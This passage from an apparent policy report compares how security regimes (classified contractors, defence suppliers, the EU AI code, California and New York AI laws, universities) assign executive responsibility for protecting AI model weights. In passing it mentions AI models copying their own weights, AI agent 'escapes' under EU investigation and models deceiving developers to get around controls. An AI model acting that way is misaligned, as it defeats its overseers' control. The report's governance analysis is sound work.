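US companies that handle classified information work under a stricter rule, part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Each has a Senior Management Official, whom eCFR's *§ 117.3 Acronyms and Definitions* defines as an employee with "ultimate authority over the facility's operations" who can order whatever is necessary to protect classified information. This is typically the chief executive or majority owner, according to the law firm Blank Rome's *NISPOM Creates New Requirements for Senior Management Officials*.

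eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* requires the senior official to appoint a facility security officer, who directs the daily work, and an official who runs a programme against insider threats. One employee may hold both posts. A company that processes classified information on its own computers also needs a security manager for those systems. The senior official may leave all the work to these people but may not delegate accountability for it. Blank Rome notes that under the previous rules the official could hand the whole programme to another employee, and that the agency supervising these companies has signalled it will hold senior officials to the new duties.

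The senior official must also stay fully informed about the facility's classified operations and make decisions based on classified threat reports. Avoiding knowledge of a serious flaw therefore no longer protects the official, because doing so is arguably already a breach of duty. To read the threat reports, the official needs a security clearance, which requires a government background investigation. An AI executive without a clearance can't see that kind of evidence about state-backed hackers and has to rely on summaries.

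If the storage server held classified data, there would be little doubt that the senior official could stop the training run to patch it. If the official chose not to, neither the facility security officer nor the head of research could take the blame in the official's place.

Each company inspects its own security at least once a year and writes a formal report on what it found and fixed. The senior official then sends the government an attestation, a signed statement by a named officer that security requirements are met. In it, the official certifies that the inspection took place, that the other key managers know the results, that the company has made appropriate corrections, and that management fully supports the security programme. The first three points are fairly easy to check, but the fourth is so vague that almost any official could sign it.

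Government reviewers carry out their own reviews, so they don't have to rely on the official's word. These reviews are sometimes unannounced and can cover any area under the company's control. A company that refuses a review loses its eligibility for classified work. Employees can also report problems to government hotlines, which might have helped the two OpenAI employees who emailed their executives about monitoring.

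The rule is stricter about exceptions than most companies are about exceptions to their own policies. A company that wants to depart from a requirement must explain in writing why it can't reasonably comply, propose an alternative and say how long the waiver should last. The waiver takes effect only if the supervising agency approves it. At an AI developer, by contrast, the person who accepts a risk usually works for the company, which saves time when the risk is accepted.

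A board can also formally exclude a director or officer from access to classified information by adopting a resolution stating that the person doesn't need it and isn't in a position to affect the company's work on it. A developer could use a similar resolution for executives and investors who have no reason to access the weights.

The main penalty is that the company loses its clearance and the work that requires it. People who deliberately mishandle classified information can go to prison, but that threat applies more to leakers than to executives who leave a server unpatched.

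### Defence suppliers

Many military suppliers hold information that is sensitive but not classified. The Pentagon checks their security through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, which has three levels. *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (eCFR, 2024) sets 15 basic requirements for suppliers at the lowest level, 110 at the second, and another 24 at the third.

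Every supplier has an Affirming Official, a senior representative who is responsible for ensuring compliance and "has the authority to affirm" it. The definition does not give the official authority to run the facility, such as the power to order a repair, take engineers off another project or stop work. A company could therefore appoint a CISO who can only recommend fixes but must affirm compliance for systems that other executives control.

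The official attests that the company has implemented, and will maintain, all applicable requirements on every system within the scope of the assessment. The statement includes the official's name, title and contact details. A new one is due after every assessment and every year after that.

CMMC is at its most precise about unfinished work. At the second level a supplier starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it fails, depending on how much damage the failure could do. It can get a conditional pass if it keeps at least 80 percent of the points, which is 88. With one exception for encryption, only failures worth a single point may stay open, and a few of those may not. A supplier can therefore have at most 22 open items:

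110 − 22 = 88

A supplier with no multifactor login loses five points and can't get even a conditional pass, however well it does elsewhere. A supplier that does get a conditional pass must close every open item and have an assessment confirm this within 180 days, or the pass expires. OpenAI's legal framework has no comparable limit on how many security flaws around the weights may stay open, or for how long.

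Suppliers can sometimes avoid the deadline, however. A requirement with a permanent exception counts as met if the supplier describes the exception, and any steps it takes to reduce the risk, in its security plan. A requirement with a temporary shortcoming also counts as met if the supplier reviews the shortcoming and can show progress towards a fix. The missing patch on the storage server might qualify, and the Affirming Official could then truthfully sign while the flaw remained.

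CMMC handles chains of suppliers better. A contractor must pass the requirements down to every subcontractor that handles the protected information, and each subcontractor has its own Affirming Official. If AI developers had imposed this on the companies that handle their data, someone at Mercor would have had to sign for its security, as would someone at any supplier that received the same data. A signature wouldn't have stopped the breach, but the manager who approved Mercor would have had a reason to ask who else was involved.

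According to the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), a supplier without a current assessment and affirmation can't win a contract that requires them or get an existing one extended. Inaccurate claims are also risky, because the Justice Department uses the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, to investigate suppliers that allegedly fall short of their cybersecurity obligations, according to Mondaq's *Department Of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*.

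It remains unsettled who should verify a company's signed claims about its security. The Pentagon at first let suppliers attest to their own security. In 2019, auditors examined a sample of suppliers and found missing multifactor login, inadequate handling of vulnerabilities and poor protection of sensitive information, Mitch and colleagues report. In response, the Pentagon planned to require independent assessments of many suppliers from 10 November 2026.

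The US defence department suspended Phase 2 of its CMMC requirements on 13 July, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026). The department argued that the cost of compliance was driving innovative companies out of defence work, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*, and gave a task force 60 days to review the whole programme. Self-assessments, annual affirmations and some government-led assessments continued in the meantime.

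The signature requirement therefore stayed in place, while the planned outside check was suspended, at least for the length of the review. That is discouraging, because the 2019 audits had shown how unreliable suppliers' own assurances were. The cost argument is a serious one for a workshop with 20 employees. Holland & Knight cite Small Business Administration figures that put the cost at up to nearly $600,000 per company, with more than 100,000 small businesses affected. But that sum is trivial for a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run.

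### Nuclear plants, hospitals and payment cards

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates security at nuclear plants through the companies licensed to run them. A company can't operate a reactor without a licence, and the commission can change, suspend or revoke it if the plant falls short on security. Licence holders report performance figures and security events to the commission, which sends inspectors mainly to plants with repeated or serious problems. The commission also publishes violations and fines.

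The commission's power over the licence is a kind of stop authority outside the company. A chief executive who could lose the whole plant has a strong reason to settle who in the company is in charge of security, even if no rule defines the job. The security chief can also argue in budget meetings that the regulator could shut the plant down, which is more persuasive than warning about an intruder who may never come.

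Health care and payment cards are useful mainly as a contrast, because both have detailed security requirements but lacked enough capable people, or good enough tools, to check whether organisations met them. The US health privacy law covers more than a million organisations, yet the office that enforces it at one point had just 60 investigators. In its early years, the office relied mostly on self-assessments, and when it began auditing a sample of organisations, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The card industry runs its own standard and uses automated scans to check compliance. Researchers tested some of the scanners and found that they missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses could receive certificates.

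### The sectors side by side

The table lists the power that each rule confers, which may be more than a particular official has in practice.

| Sector | Who answers for security? | What authority comes with the role? | What do they sign? | Who checks? | What is the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity grid | CIP Senior Manager, identified by name | Overall authority for carrying out the standards; can delegate specific actions in writing | Approval of security policies at least every 15 months | NERC or a regional body | Penalties for the utility |
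| Classified contractors | Senior Management Official, usually the chief executive or owner | Ultimate authority over the facility; can't delegate accountability | Annual certificate about the company's self-inspection | Government reviewers, sometimes unannounced | Loss of clearance; prison for deliberate mishandling |
| Defence suppliers | Affirming Official | Authority to affirm compliance | Statement of compliance after each assessment and every year | The supplier itself, with some government assessments; wider outside checks suspended in July 2026 | No contract; possible fraud investigation |
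| Nuclear plants | The company that holds the licence | Permission to operate | Reports on performance and security events | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Fines, published violations, loss of the licence |
| Frontier AI developers | Whoever the company chooses, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Varies; rarely includes clear power to halt a run over a security flaw | Whatever the company's own policy calls for | Mostly the company and reviewers it hires | Mainly lost business and reputation, plus any penalties under newer AI laws |

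Only the classified rule comes close to meeting all three conditions for accountability. The senior official has the authority to act and a duty to stay informed, and a government agency can take away the company's work. The grid rule defines authority in a similar way but relies largely on documents to test it. The rule for defence suppliers requires a named person to make a promise but lets the company decide whether that person can keep it.

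### RAND's comparison of security regimes

Mitch and colleagues studied regimes like these to learn what might work for AI. They read official and academic documents, wrote case studies and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. They refer to seven regimes in the text but list eight in the overview table. The extra one is FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US government use. It is missing from the later comparison table, although they still draw lessons from it in the text.

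They conclude that a working regime needs four elements: an overseer with enough legal power, staff and expertise; clear security requirements; a way to verify that companies meet them; and a means of enforcement. Regimes with a weak element tended to get less compliance. For example, the grid's regime lacked enforcement before 2005, and the health privacy regime has been short of staff.

None of the four elements is a named person inside the regulated company. The comparison treats a company as a single actor that weighs the costs and benefits of security. That is a reasonable simplification for a regulator, but it leaves out conflicts between departments, like the one over the storage server. A fine gives the company a reason to improve security, but someone inside still needs the authority to make the changes.

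The researchers used the four elements to develop three possible regimes for AI, plus a fourth option without a regime. The ratings are their own judgements about programmes that don't exist yet.

| Option | What a developer risks by falling short | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards for high-risk models | Fines, suspended operations, public exposure | High | High | High |
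| Government authorisation for models that federal agencies use | Loss of federal business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry group | Loss of the certificate, public exposure | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Only what the market imposes | Low | Low | Low |

Under the mandatory option, developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours, undergo audits and, at the highest tier, face attack tests by government teams. Each documentation gap or late report might bring a fine of $100,000 to $500,000. The fine for a systemic failure would start at $10 million and could rise by $5 million a day until the developer fixed it, up to perhaps 2 percent of annual revenue. The regulator could also halt the training or release of a model until the developer resolved critical security problems.

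The power to halt training is probably a stronger threat than a fine. A developer that skips a 48-hour patch does so to save time, and it might willingly pay $500,000 for a two-day lead over a rival. If a regulator could stop the run for a month, the developer would risk losing more time than it saved, which would give the head of research their own reason to want the server patched.

The fourth option would let developers choose their own protections. The government would help write standards, share intelligence about attackers, and give developers more access to its testers and staff-vetting programmes. Most of the interviews are relevant to this option, because the researchers asked which security measures developers found hardest and where the government could help.

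The study acknowledges several limits. It included interviews with relatively few current employees of AI developers, and some federal experts were reluctant to talk during the change of administration. It looked mainly at US regimes. Most importantly, there was too little public data on how secure the regulated companies are to draw firm conclusions about which approach gives the best security. The study has better evidence on compliance, but a company can comply with a rule and still have weak security.

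### What carries over to model weights

Model weights differ from a power station or a tank of chemicals in ways that affect which of these rules are worth copying.

Theft of model weights can be harder to notice than a blackout or a missing chemical tank, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the originals in place. Rules that depend on someone noticing an incident therefore carry over badly. For instance, the public list of health data breaches embarrasses only organisations that know about their breaches. Rules that require something on a fixed date, whether or not anything has gone wrong, carry over much better. Examples are the annual certificate of classified contractors and the 180-day limit for defence suppliers. Classified documents are also the closest match for weights, because a spy can copy them without a trace too. However, a training run needs constant access to the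 weights, whereas most secret documents can be kept in a safe.

Weights and the systems around them also change every few weeks or months. If a developer reviewed its policies every 15 months, as the grid rule allows, it could train and release several models between reviews. An annual signature would describe clusters that no longer exist. The rule for defence suppliers is a better guide, because it requires a new affirmation after each assessment as well as every year. An AI developer could similarly require a signature before a large training run starts or when a copy of the weights moves to a new cluster. The rules about naming the responsible executive need less adjustment. Senior executives don't change monthly, so a 30-day limit for updating the record of who is in charge would suit an AI developer as well as a utility.

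A regulator's guidance can also become outdated. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without reviewing or updating its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants, and the programme's legal authority expired in 2023. Flexible standards set a result and let the company choose how to achieve it. Mitch and colleagues consider this an advantage because companies can adapt to new threats. One result they suggest for AI is preventing sophisticated state attackers from stealing or tampering with the weights.

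That is the right goal, but no executive could honestly certify that the company has achieved it. Anthropic has already conceded that it is vulnerable to some such attackers. An executive can certify that particular protections are in place, that someone has tested them, and that an attached list contains every serious flaw the company knows about and has not fixed. A regulator might therefore set the result as the goal but ask executives to certify only what they can know. The list of unfixed flaws would be the most valuable part of the certification, but also the part companies would most want to leave out, because a leaked copy would help an attacker. The regulator would have to read it under strict controls.

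Few outsiders can inspect a frontier developer, because inspectors need to understand training systems and would see secrets that a rival or a foreign state would pay a great deal for. The classified regime offers a practical model, with inspectors who have clearances and a right to arrive unannounced. Mitch and colleagues suggest that attack testers from the National Security Agency or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, who already test defence contractors for free, could do part of the job. The small number of frontier developers also helps. Sixty investigators were far too few for a million health care organisations but would be plenty for a dozen AI companies, if the government could find 60 people with the right skills.

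Most of the harm from a theft of model weights could fall on people outside the company. Chemical and nuclear plants pose the same problem, and the US government responded with mandatory rules for both. Rules that depend on contracts are weaker because a developer can decline the contract. Even a developer that wants federal business can keep much of its infrastructure outside those rules. Mitch and colleagues point out that federal agencies can use OpenAI and Anthropic models through approved cloud services without the developers having to apply the full set of government controls to their own development environments. The agency's copy of the weights may then be well protected while another copy sits on a research cluster with whatever protection the developer chose.

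Caution about strict rules is reasonable. The researchers note that, unlike the grid, frontier AI has little history of security lapses that seriously harmed the public. Expensive requirements could also favour the richest developers, or slow American companies while Chinese ones carry on. But a regulator who waits for a disaster can't get stolen weights back afterwards, and utilities followed voluntary rules for nearly 40 years between the two great blackouts.

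The objections about cost also apply much more to isolated data centres and outside inspections than to naming a responsible person. A developer could adopt the best parts of the grid and classified rules in a few pages. It would name one executive who can stop a training run, record each power the executive delegates, and make that executive responsible for finding security problems. The developer would incur the expense later, when the executive stops a run.

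## What do AI laws and codes require of company leaders?

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States require large developers to have security measures for their weights, but mostly let the company decide who is in charge. They don't require a developer to appoint an executive who can stop a training run, and only the company pays penalties if it breaks the rules.

These laws followed the voluntary promises that companies made to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024.

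### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that only the most capable models could cause. A code of practice, written by independent experts and published by the European Commission in July 2025, offers one way to meet those obligations. Signing the code is optional, but companies must comply with the Act either way. The part on security, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is for very few companies. Its lead drafters assumed it would apply to between five and 15.

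A developer that signs the code must decide which attackers its security should stop. These must include insiders and an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This minimum is close to RAND's SL3. A developer has to plan for state hackers only if it expects them to attack. The code's definition of insiders includes senior managers, spies who get themselves hired, and AI models that try to copy themselves. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders from its security standard seems to conflict with that definition, though the code doesn't specify how skilled the insiders are.

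Several of the code's detailed measures address unmanaged devices. A developer should keep a registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, get an alert when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, and recheck at least every six months who and what can access the weights. A company with a forgotten checkpoint on a researcher's laptop would not meet the registry measure. The code is weaker on repairs. It includes "regular software updates and patch management" but sets no deadline, so the storage server with the known flaw could stay unpatched for a long time.

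A developer can replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same objective if it explains the change to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. The developer can also phase measures in as its models become more capable. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download, which is reasonable because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

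### Four kinds of responsibility

The code also calls for each developer to divide responsibility for systemic risk, including the risk from stolen weights. A company that follows the arrangement in the table is presumed to comply, but it may choose a different arrangement. The last column shows how the arrangement in the table applies to the storage server.

| Responsibility | Who holds it | What that person or body would do about the server |
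|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body | Ask whether repairs to systems with weights are late |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, helped by their managers | Decide whether to stop the training run for the patch |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who doesn't run research or products, such as a chief risk officer | Assess the risk and warn if it is too high |
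| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate | Check that the process works and report to the board |

The best feature of this arrangement is that it gives the risk to someone who can act on it. The head of research, who could already stop the run, would own the risk and so couldn't treat the flaw as the security team's problem. The board would also have to make sure risk owners have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

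However, the head of research also has the strongest reason to keep the run going. To address this, the code has an independent executive monitor the risk, but it doesn't give that executive the power to overrule the head of research. It also lets several executives share ownership. The arrangement doesn't mention the CISO, who could be the independent monitor only if they belong to the company's top management.

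The code requires a developer to describe in its safety framework how it divides responsibility, but not to name a person publicly or have anyone sign for security. The AI Office gets the full framework within five business days of its approval, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), while the public may see only a summary. European officials should therefore be able to find out which job carries the responsibility, even if outsiders can't.

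Before releasing a model, the developer must also explain to the AI Office why the remaining risks are acceptable, what would make that reasoning fail and how it decided to go ahead. This requirement probably explains the similar procedure in OpenAI's legal framework, which also requires no named signatory. The developer must also keep track of its key decisions about systemic risk and show them to the AI Office on request. Deciding not to patch a server that stores checkpoints could arguably count as a key decision, but failing to patch it through oversight would not.

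### Who signed, and what Europe can enforce

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign and complained that the code restricts innovation. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. Companies that haven't signed must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. All companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

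Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The percentage is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million, which includes all the best-known developers. Losing the European market would probably worry these developers more than the fine.

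The European Commission prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues". It sent its first formal requests for information in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* or the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In some of the requests, it asked how developers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats. The Commission hasn't published the recipients' names.

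In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI over the summer's hacking incidents. The proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The Act exempts some research, but Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission agrees, this reading could also help protect unreleased weights. The people who drafted the code's security chapter doubted that the Commission had enough staff for this work and urged it to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

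### California's SB 53

California's law, which took effect in January 2026, applies mainly to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires the framework to describe the company's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders.

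The law does not specify how strong those practices must be. A developer can comply by following a weak plan but can be penalized for falling slightly short of a strict one, so a cautious lawyer would advise promising as little as possible. Publication partly counters this incentive because customers and rivals can compare the plans. A company that materially changes its plan has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. It may remove details that would help attackers, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

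The framework must also cover "internal governance practices" that make sure the company carries out its plan. A company could meet this requirement by giving one executive the power to halt a training run, or by describing a committee that meets every quarter. The law doesn't mention a CISO, an accountable executive or a signature.

SB 53 does more to get information to leaders. Large developers must give certain employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers or breaches of the law. They must update whoever made the report every month, and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. If the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring had used a process like this, the directors should have heard about it too.

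The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of the most serious incidents. It applies to reports about a specific danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Failing to follow a published framework is a breach, so a security engineer who reported that the company was ignoring its framework's promises about weights would have a fairly strong case for protection, even if there had been no theft. A storage engineer whose job doesn't formally include such risks might not, although California's general whistleblower law could still help.

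The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The company pays.

### New York removes its clause on senior staff

New York came closer to making individuals responsible. An early version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, posted on the New York State Senate website, required a developer to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and the replacement she signed on 27 March 2026 does not include that duty.

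The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the old article and lists ten subjects that a developer's framework must cover. The list is almost identical to California's and doesn't include designating senior staff. Some legal guides can mislead readers on this point, such as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, which still lists the duty because it predates the amendments.

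The change seems to have been a side effect of copying California rather than a judgement that nobody should be in charge. Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), which doesn't mention any objection to the clause itself.

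From 1 January 2027, a large developer will instead have to give New York the names of three contacts. Their legal duty is to receive questions from officials, which a junior lawyer could do without knowing where the weights are stored.

New York is stricter than California in other ways. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, including the security of unreleased weights. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will supervise developers and can write further rules. The department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, so it may bring back some of the provisions lawmakers removed.

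New York is already preparing to enforce its law. It has opened a registration portal, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help officials review companies' frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a similar law in Illinois, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, will require independent audits. Those audits could show whether a company keeps its promises about weights, which neither California nor New York requires an outsider to check.

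### Federal policy

The federal government could weaken these state laws before anyone has tested them in court. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws if they conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". The administration later called for federal law to override state rules, including rules on how companies develop AI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California and New York laws prime targets. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

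If that happened without a federal replacement, large developers would no longer be legally required to publish how they protect their weights, at least in those two states. Employees in California could also lose their reporting channel to the board.

Some members of Congress want stricter federal rules. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a bill on 24 September, separate from the one that followed the Hugging Face breach. Their bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

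A daily penalty suits security flaws better than a fixed one because it grows the longer a company waits to fix the flaw. A 30-day violation could cost a company $7.5 million under the Schatz-Warner bill, compared with at most $1 million for a single violation in California.

### If someone steals the weights

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion discovers on Monday 1 February 2027 that someone has copied the weights of its best unreleased model from the unpatched storage server. The company has signed the European code and falls under both state laws. As far as it knows, nobody has been hurt.

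Under the code, the developer must report the theft to the AI Office within five days, by Saturday 6 February. The report must describe what happened, any harm and how the developer is responding. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The code doesn't require the developer to identify the executive who left the server unpatched.

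California and New York generally don't require companies to report a theft of model weights that hasn't yet injured anyone, even if the thief is dangerous. In both states, a theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Both also have a 24-hour reporting rule for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it applies only to critical safety incidents.

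A developer might have to report its own model copying its weights but not a foreign spy stealing them. Both states require a report, even if no one has been hurt, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The requirement doesn't cover deception during a test designed to provoke it.

Suppose that on Monday 1 March the developer learns that a criminal has used the stolen model in an attack that injured someone. New York requires a report within 72 hours of the developer having good reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, so the report is due on Thursday 4 March. California allows 15 days, until 16 March. A spy who uses the model quietly may never trigger either deadline, and the developer may never learn how the spy used it.

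| Law | Report due if nobody is hurt | Report due after the injury | Who could pay | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, following the code | AI Office, by 6 February | Updates continue | The company | $600 million (3 percent of revenue) |
| California's SB 53 | None | Office of Emergency Services, by 16 March | The company | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | None | Office in the Department of Financial Services, by 4 March | The company | $1 million at first, then $3 million per violation |

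The penalties in the table are not automatic. The Commission enforces the Act rather than the code, so a developer that missed the code's deadline could argue that it had met its legal obligations in another way. In the two states, the theft isn't itself a violation, so the attorney general would have to show that the company broke its published framework, filed a report late or misled the public. If the company had promised in its framework to patch serious flaws within seven days but left the server unpatched for three weeks, the case would be fairly simple. If it had promised only to "manage vulnerabilities appropriately", it would probably escape a penalty.

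A developer of this size earns $1 million in less than half an hour. The European maximum is large enough to get a board's attention, but the company would pay that fine too. None of these penalties applies to the head of research who kept the run going or to a chief executive who never asked about the server. The company could still dismiss someone, but its leaders would choose whom. New York's law also lets a developer argue that another person or company was responsible for the harm, which might shift attention to a contractor.

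### Should the law choose the officer?

The best argument for letting companies choose which executive is answerable is that they divide power in different ways. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development decisions, while at OpenAI a product executive recently took charge of securing internal systems. A law that made the CISO answerable at every developer might place responsibility on someone who can't stop a training run or assign engineers to repairs.

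Job titles also change faster than laws, as the end of OpenAI's Preparedness team showed. A statute that lists job titles could soon go out of date, and lawmakers would need months to amend it.

One argument for legally requiring developers to name a responsible executive is that most of the frameworks SaferAI examined had no executive risk officer. Without a requirement, a developer can also avoid deciding who is responsible, or appoint someone with little power, as a defence supplier can with its Affirming Official. A named executive would give officials someone to question before a theft, when the answers could still prevent it.

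A law can reconcile these arguments by defining the authority and letting the company choose the person, as the rule for the electricity grid does. A similar rule for AI would have to include the power to halt a training run.

New York's deleted clause would not have achieved this, so its loss matters less than it first appears. "Senior personnel" could have meant five people, and the clause made them responsible for compliance without giving them any power to enforce it.

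The state could still take a small step without a new law. Developers' registrations must include whatever information the new office requires, so officials could probably use the form to ask which executive can stop a training run to fix a security flaw. A company with no such executive would have to tell its regulator so.

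## Who is responsible in universities and research institutes?

If a regulator asked who can halt a training run over a security flaw, a university would find it harder to answer than a company would. Everyone at a company ultimately reports to one chief executive. At a university, the person in charge of a computer is often the professor whose grant paid for it, and university leaders may hesitate to overrule a professor who brings in money.

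### How a university divides control

The principal investigator is the researcher who leads a funded project and has to deliver its results. Principal investigators usually control the project's budget, so they choose the computers and often hire the people who maintain them. Central IT runs the campus network and gives advice. Decker (2023), a former chief information officer of a Penn State laboratory, writes in his *First Amended Complaint* against the university that it had about 84 separate IT organisations in 2015.

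If the unpatched storage server were in a university laboratory, the principal investigator could stop the training run and order the patch, which is more authority than many CISOs have at AI developers. But the investigator has little reason to do so, because it would delay the project, and the university, not the investigator, would be held responsible for a theft. The campus CISO may be able to disconnect the server from the network, but an investigator with influential friends can get that decision reversed.

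Responsibility is even weaker when several institutions share a cluster. The host university's engineers can patch the machines, but researchers elsewhere decide what to store on them. When a doctoral student at another university leaves, the host's engineers may not know to close the account unless someone tells them. Such departures are frequent because many research posts last only a few years. Security chiefs can leave just as quickly. According to Decker, four people served as Penn State's CISO between 2015 and 2022. Three were interim, and one was also a dean.

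### Which institutes hold sensitive AI assets?

Most models that academics train are not worth stealing, because the researchers publish them or better ones are free to download. A few kinds of institution hold most of the sensitive assets.

A national laboratory that runs a company's AI model on its own machines needs a copy of the weights. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to run one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The security of that copy depends on the laboratory and the contractor that operates it, however well OpenAI guards the original. Los Alamos has guarded nuclear secrets for decades, so it is probably better prepared than any university.

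Public computing programmes, such as the US National AI Research Resource pilot and Britain's Isambard-AI, give academics time on large clusters. Each cluster can hold checkpoints and data from many research groups, and its operator may not know which are sensitive. If a project becomes valuable halfway through, it could still have only the protection its researchers chose at the start.

Government safety institutes, including Britain's AI Security Institute, and outside evaluators such as METR and Irregular test some models before release. They usually access these models on the developer's servers rather than holding copies of the weights.

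### Outside evaluators

An evaluator's login can still be valuable because it may give access to an unreleased model with some safeguards switched off. A thief who steals the login can use the model until someone notices. The developer can then close the account, but that doesn't recover any files stolen from the evaluator, which may include records of the model's reasoning and descriptions of unfixed weaknesses.

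The developer decides which evaluators to trust and how much access each one needs. The evaluator's director is responsible for its staff, laptops and files. Their contract should assign any duty that could fall to either of them, such as confirming that a test machine is offline, which neither Anthropic nor Irregular did reliably in 2026. A small non-profit may not be able to afford a full-time CISO, but it can name one person who is responsible for its access and can suspend a test.

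Evaluators also need independence, so a developer should have only limited control over their computers. A developer that managed all of METR's laptops might be able to read criticism of its models before METR published it. The developer could instead lend METR laptops that it manages for testing, while METR writes its reports on its own machines. This arrangement matters more as developers give evaluators more access, as Anthropic has agreed to do for METR.

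### Georgia Tech's laboratory without antivirus software

Court documents about the Georgia Institute of Technology give an unusually detailed account of how a university can fail to enforce security. The institute's Astrolavos Lab, which develops ways to identify who is behind cyberattacks, worked on two contracts with the US military. The Georgia Tech Research Corporation (GTRC), a separate non-profit, signed the contracts, passed the work to the university and shared the payments with it. GTRC had therefore promised to protect data on computers it didn't run.

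The laboratory began work in late 2016 and had to meet the military's security requirements by the end of 2017. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint-in-Intervention* (2024), it had no security plan until February 2020. That plan covered the servers and one laptop belonging to the laboratory's director but omitted most other desktops and laptops, including some that staff used to connect to those servers.

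In 2019, when a member of the university's compliance team suggested antivirus software, the director called it a "nonstarter" in an email. The team member later testified that university executives had pressed his team to let the laboratory rely on other measures, such as the campus firewall. But the firewall's antivirus feature was switched off, although the laboratory's head of IT had assumed it was working.

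In November 2021 the laboratory asked Kyle Koza, a university security engineer, to open one of its servers to the internet. Koza refused because the server lacked the required software. Craig and Koza's *Complaint* (2022) quotes the laboratory's system administrator, who replied that the director wouldn't approve the software and that the delay was "holding up research efforts". The administrator believed the laboratory had an exemption. The laboratory's security plan recorded that it used no such software, but Koza found that no laboratory-wide exemption existed.

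Koza and his manager, Christopher Craig, took the problem to GTRC's general manager, who had the laboratory's billing suspended because an invoice sent during a known violation could count as a false claim. Accounting staff told the director about the suspension on 6 December. The director, who had resisted the software for two years, then gave way, and it was in place by the evening of 9 December.

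Craig and Koza also allege that the university resumed billing before it had fixed the security problems. If so, the general manager's power to stop billing worked, but someone gave up that leverage too soon.

### A score for the whole campus

From late 2020, the military required a security score out of 110 for every system a contractor used for this kind of work. On 3 December 2020, the head of Georgia Tech's compliance team and a colleague submitted a score of 98 for the entire campus. But Georgia Tech had hundreds of independent systems, including at least one in nearly every laboratory, and no campus-wide system to score.

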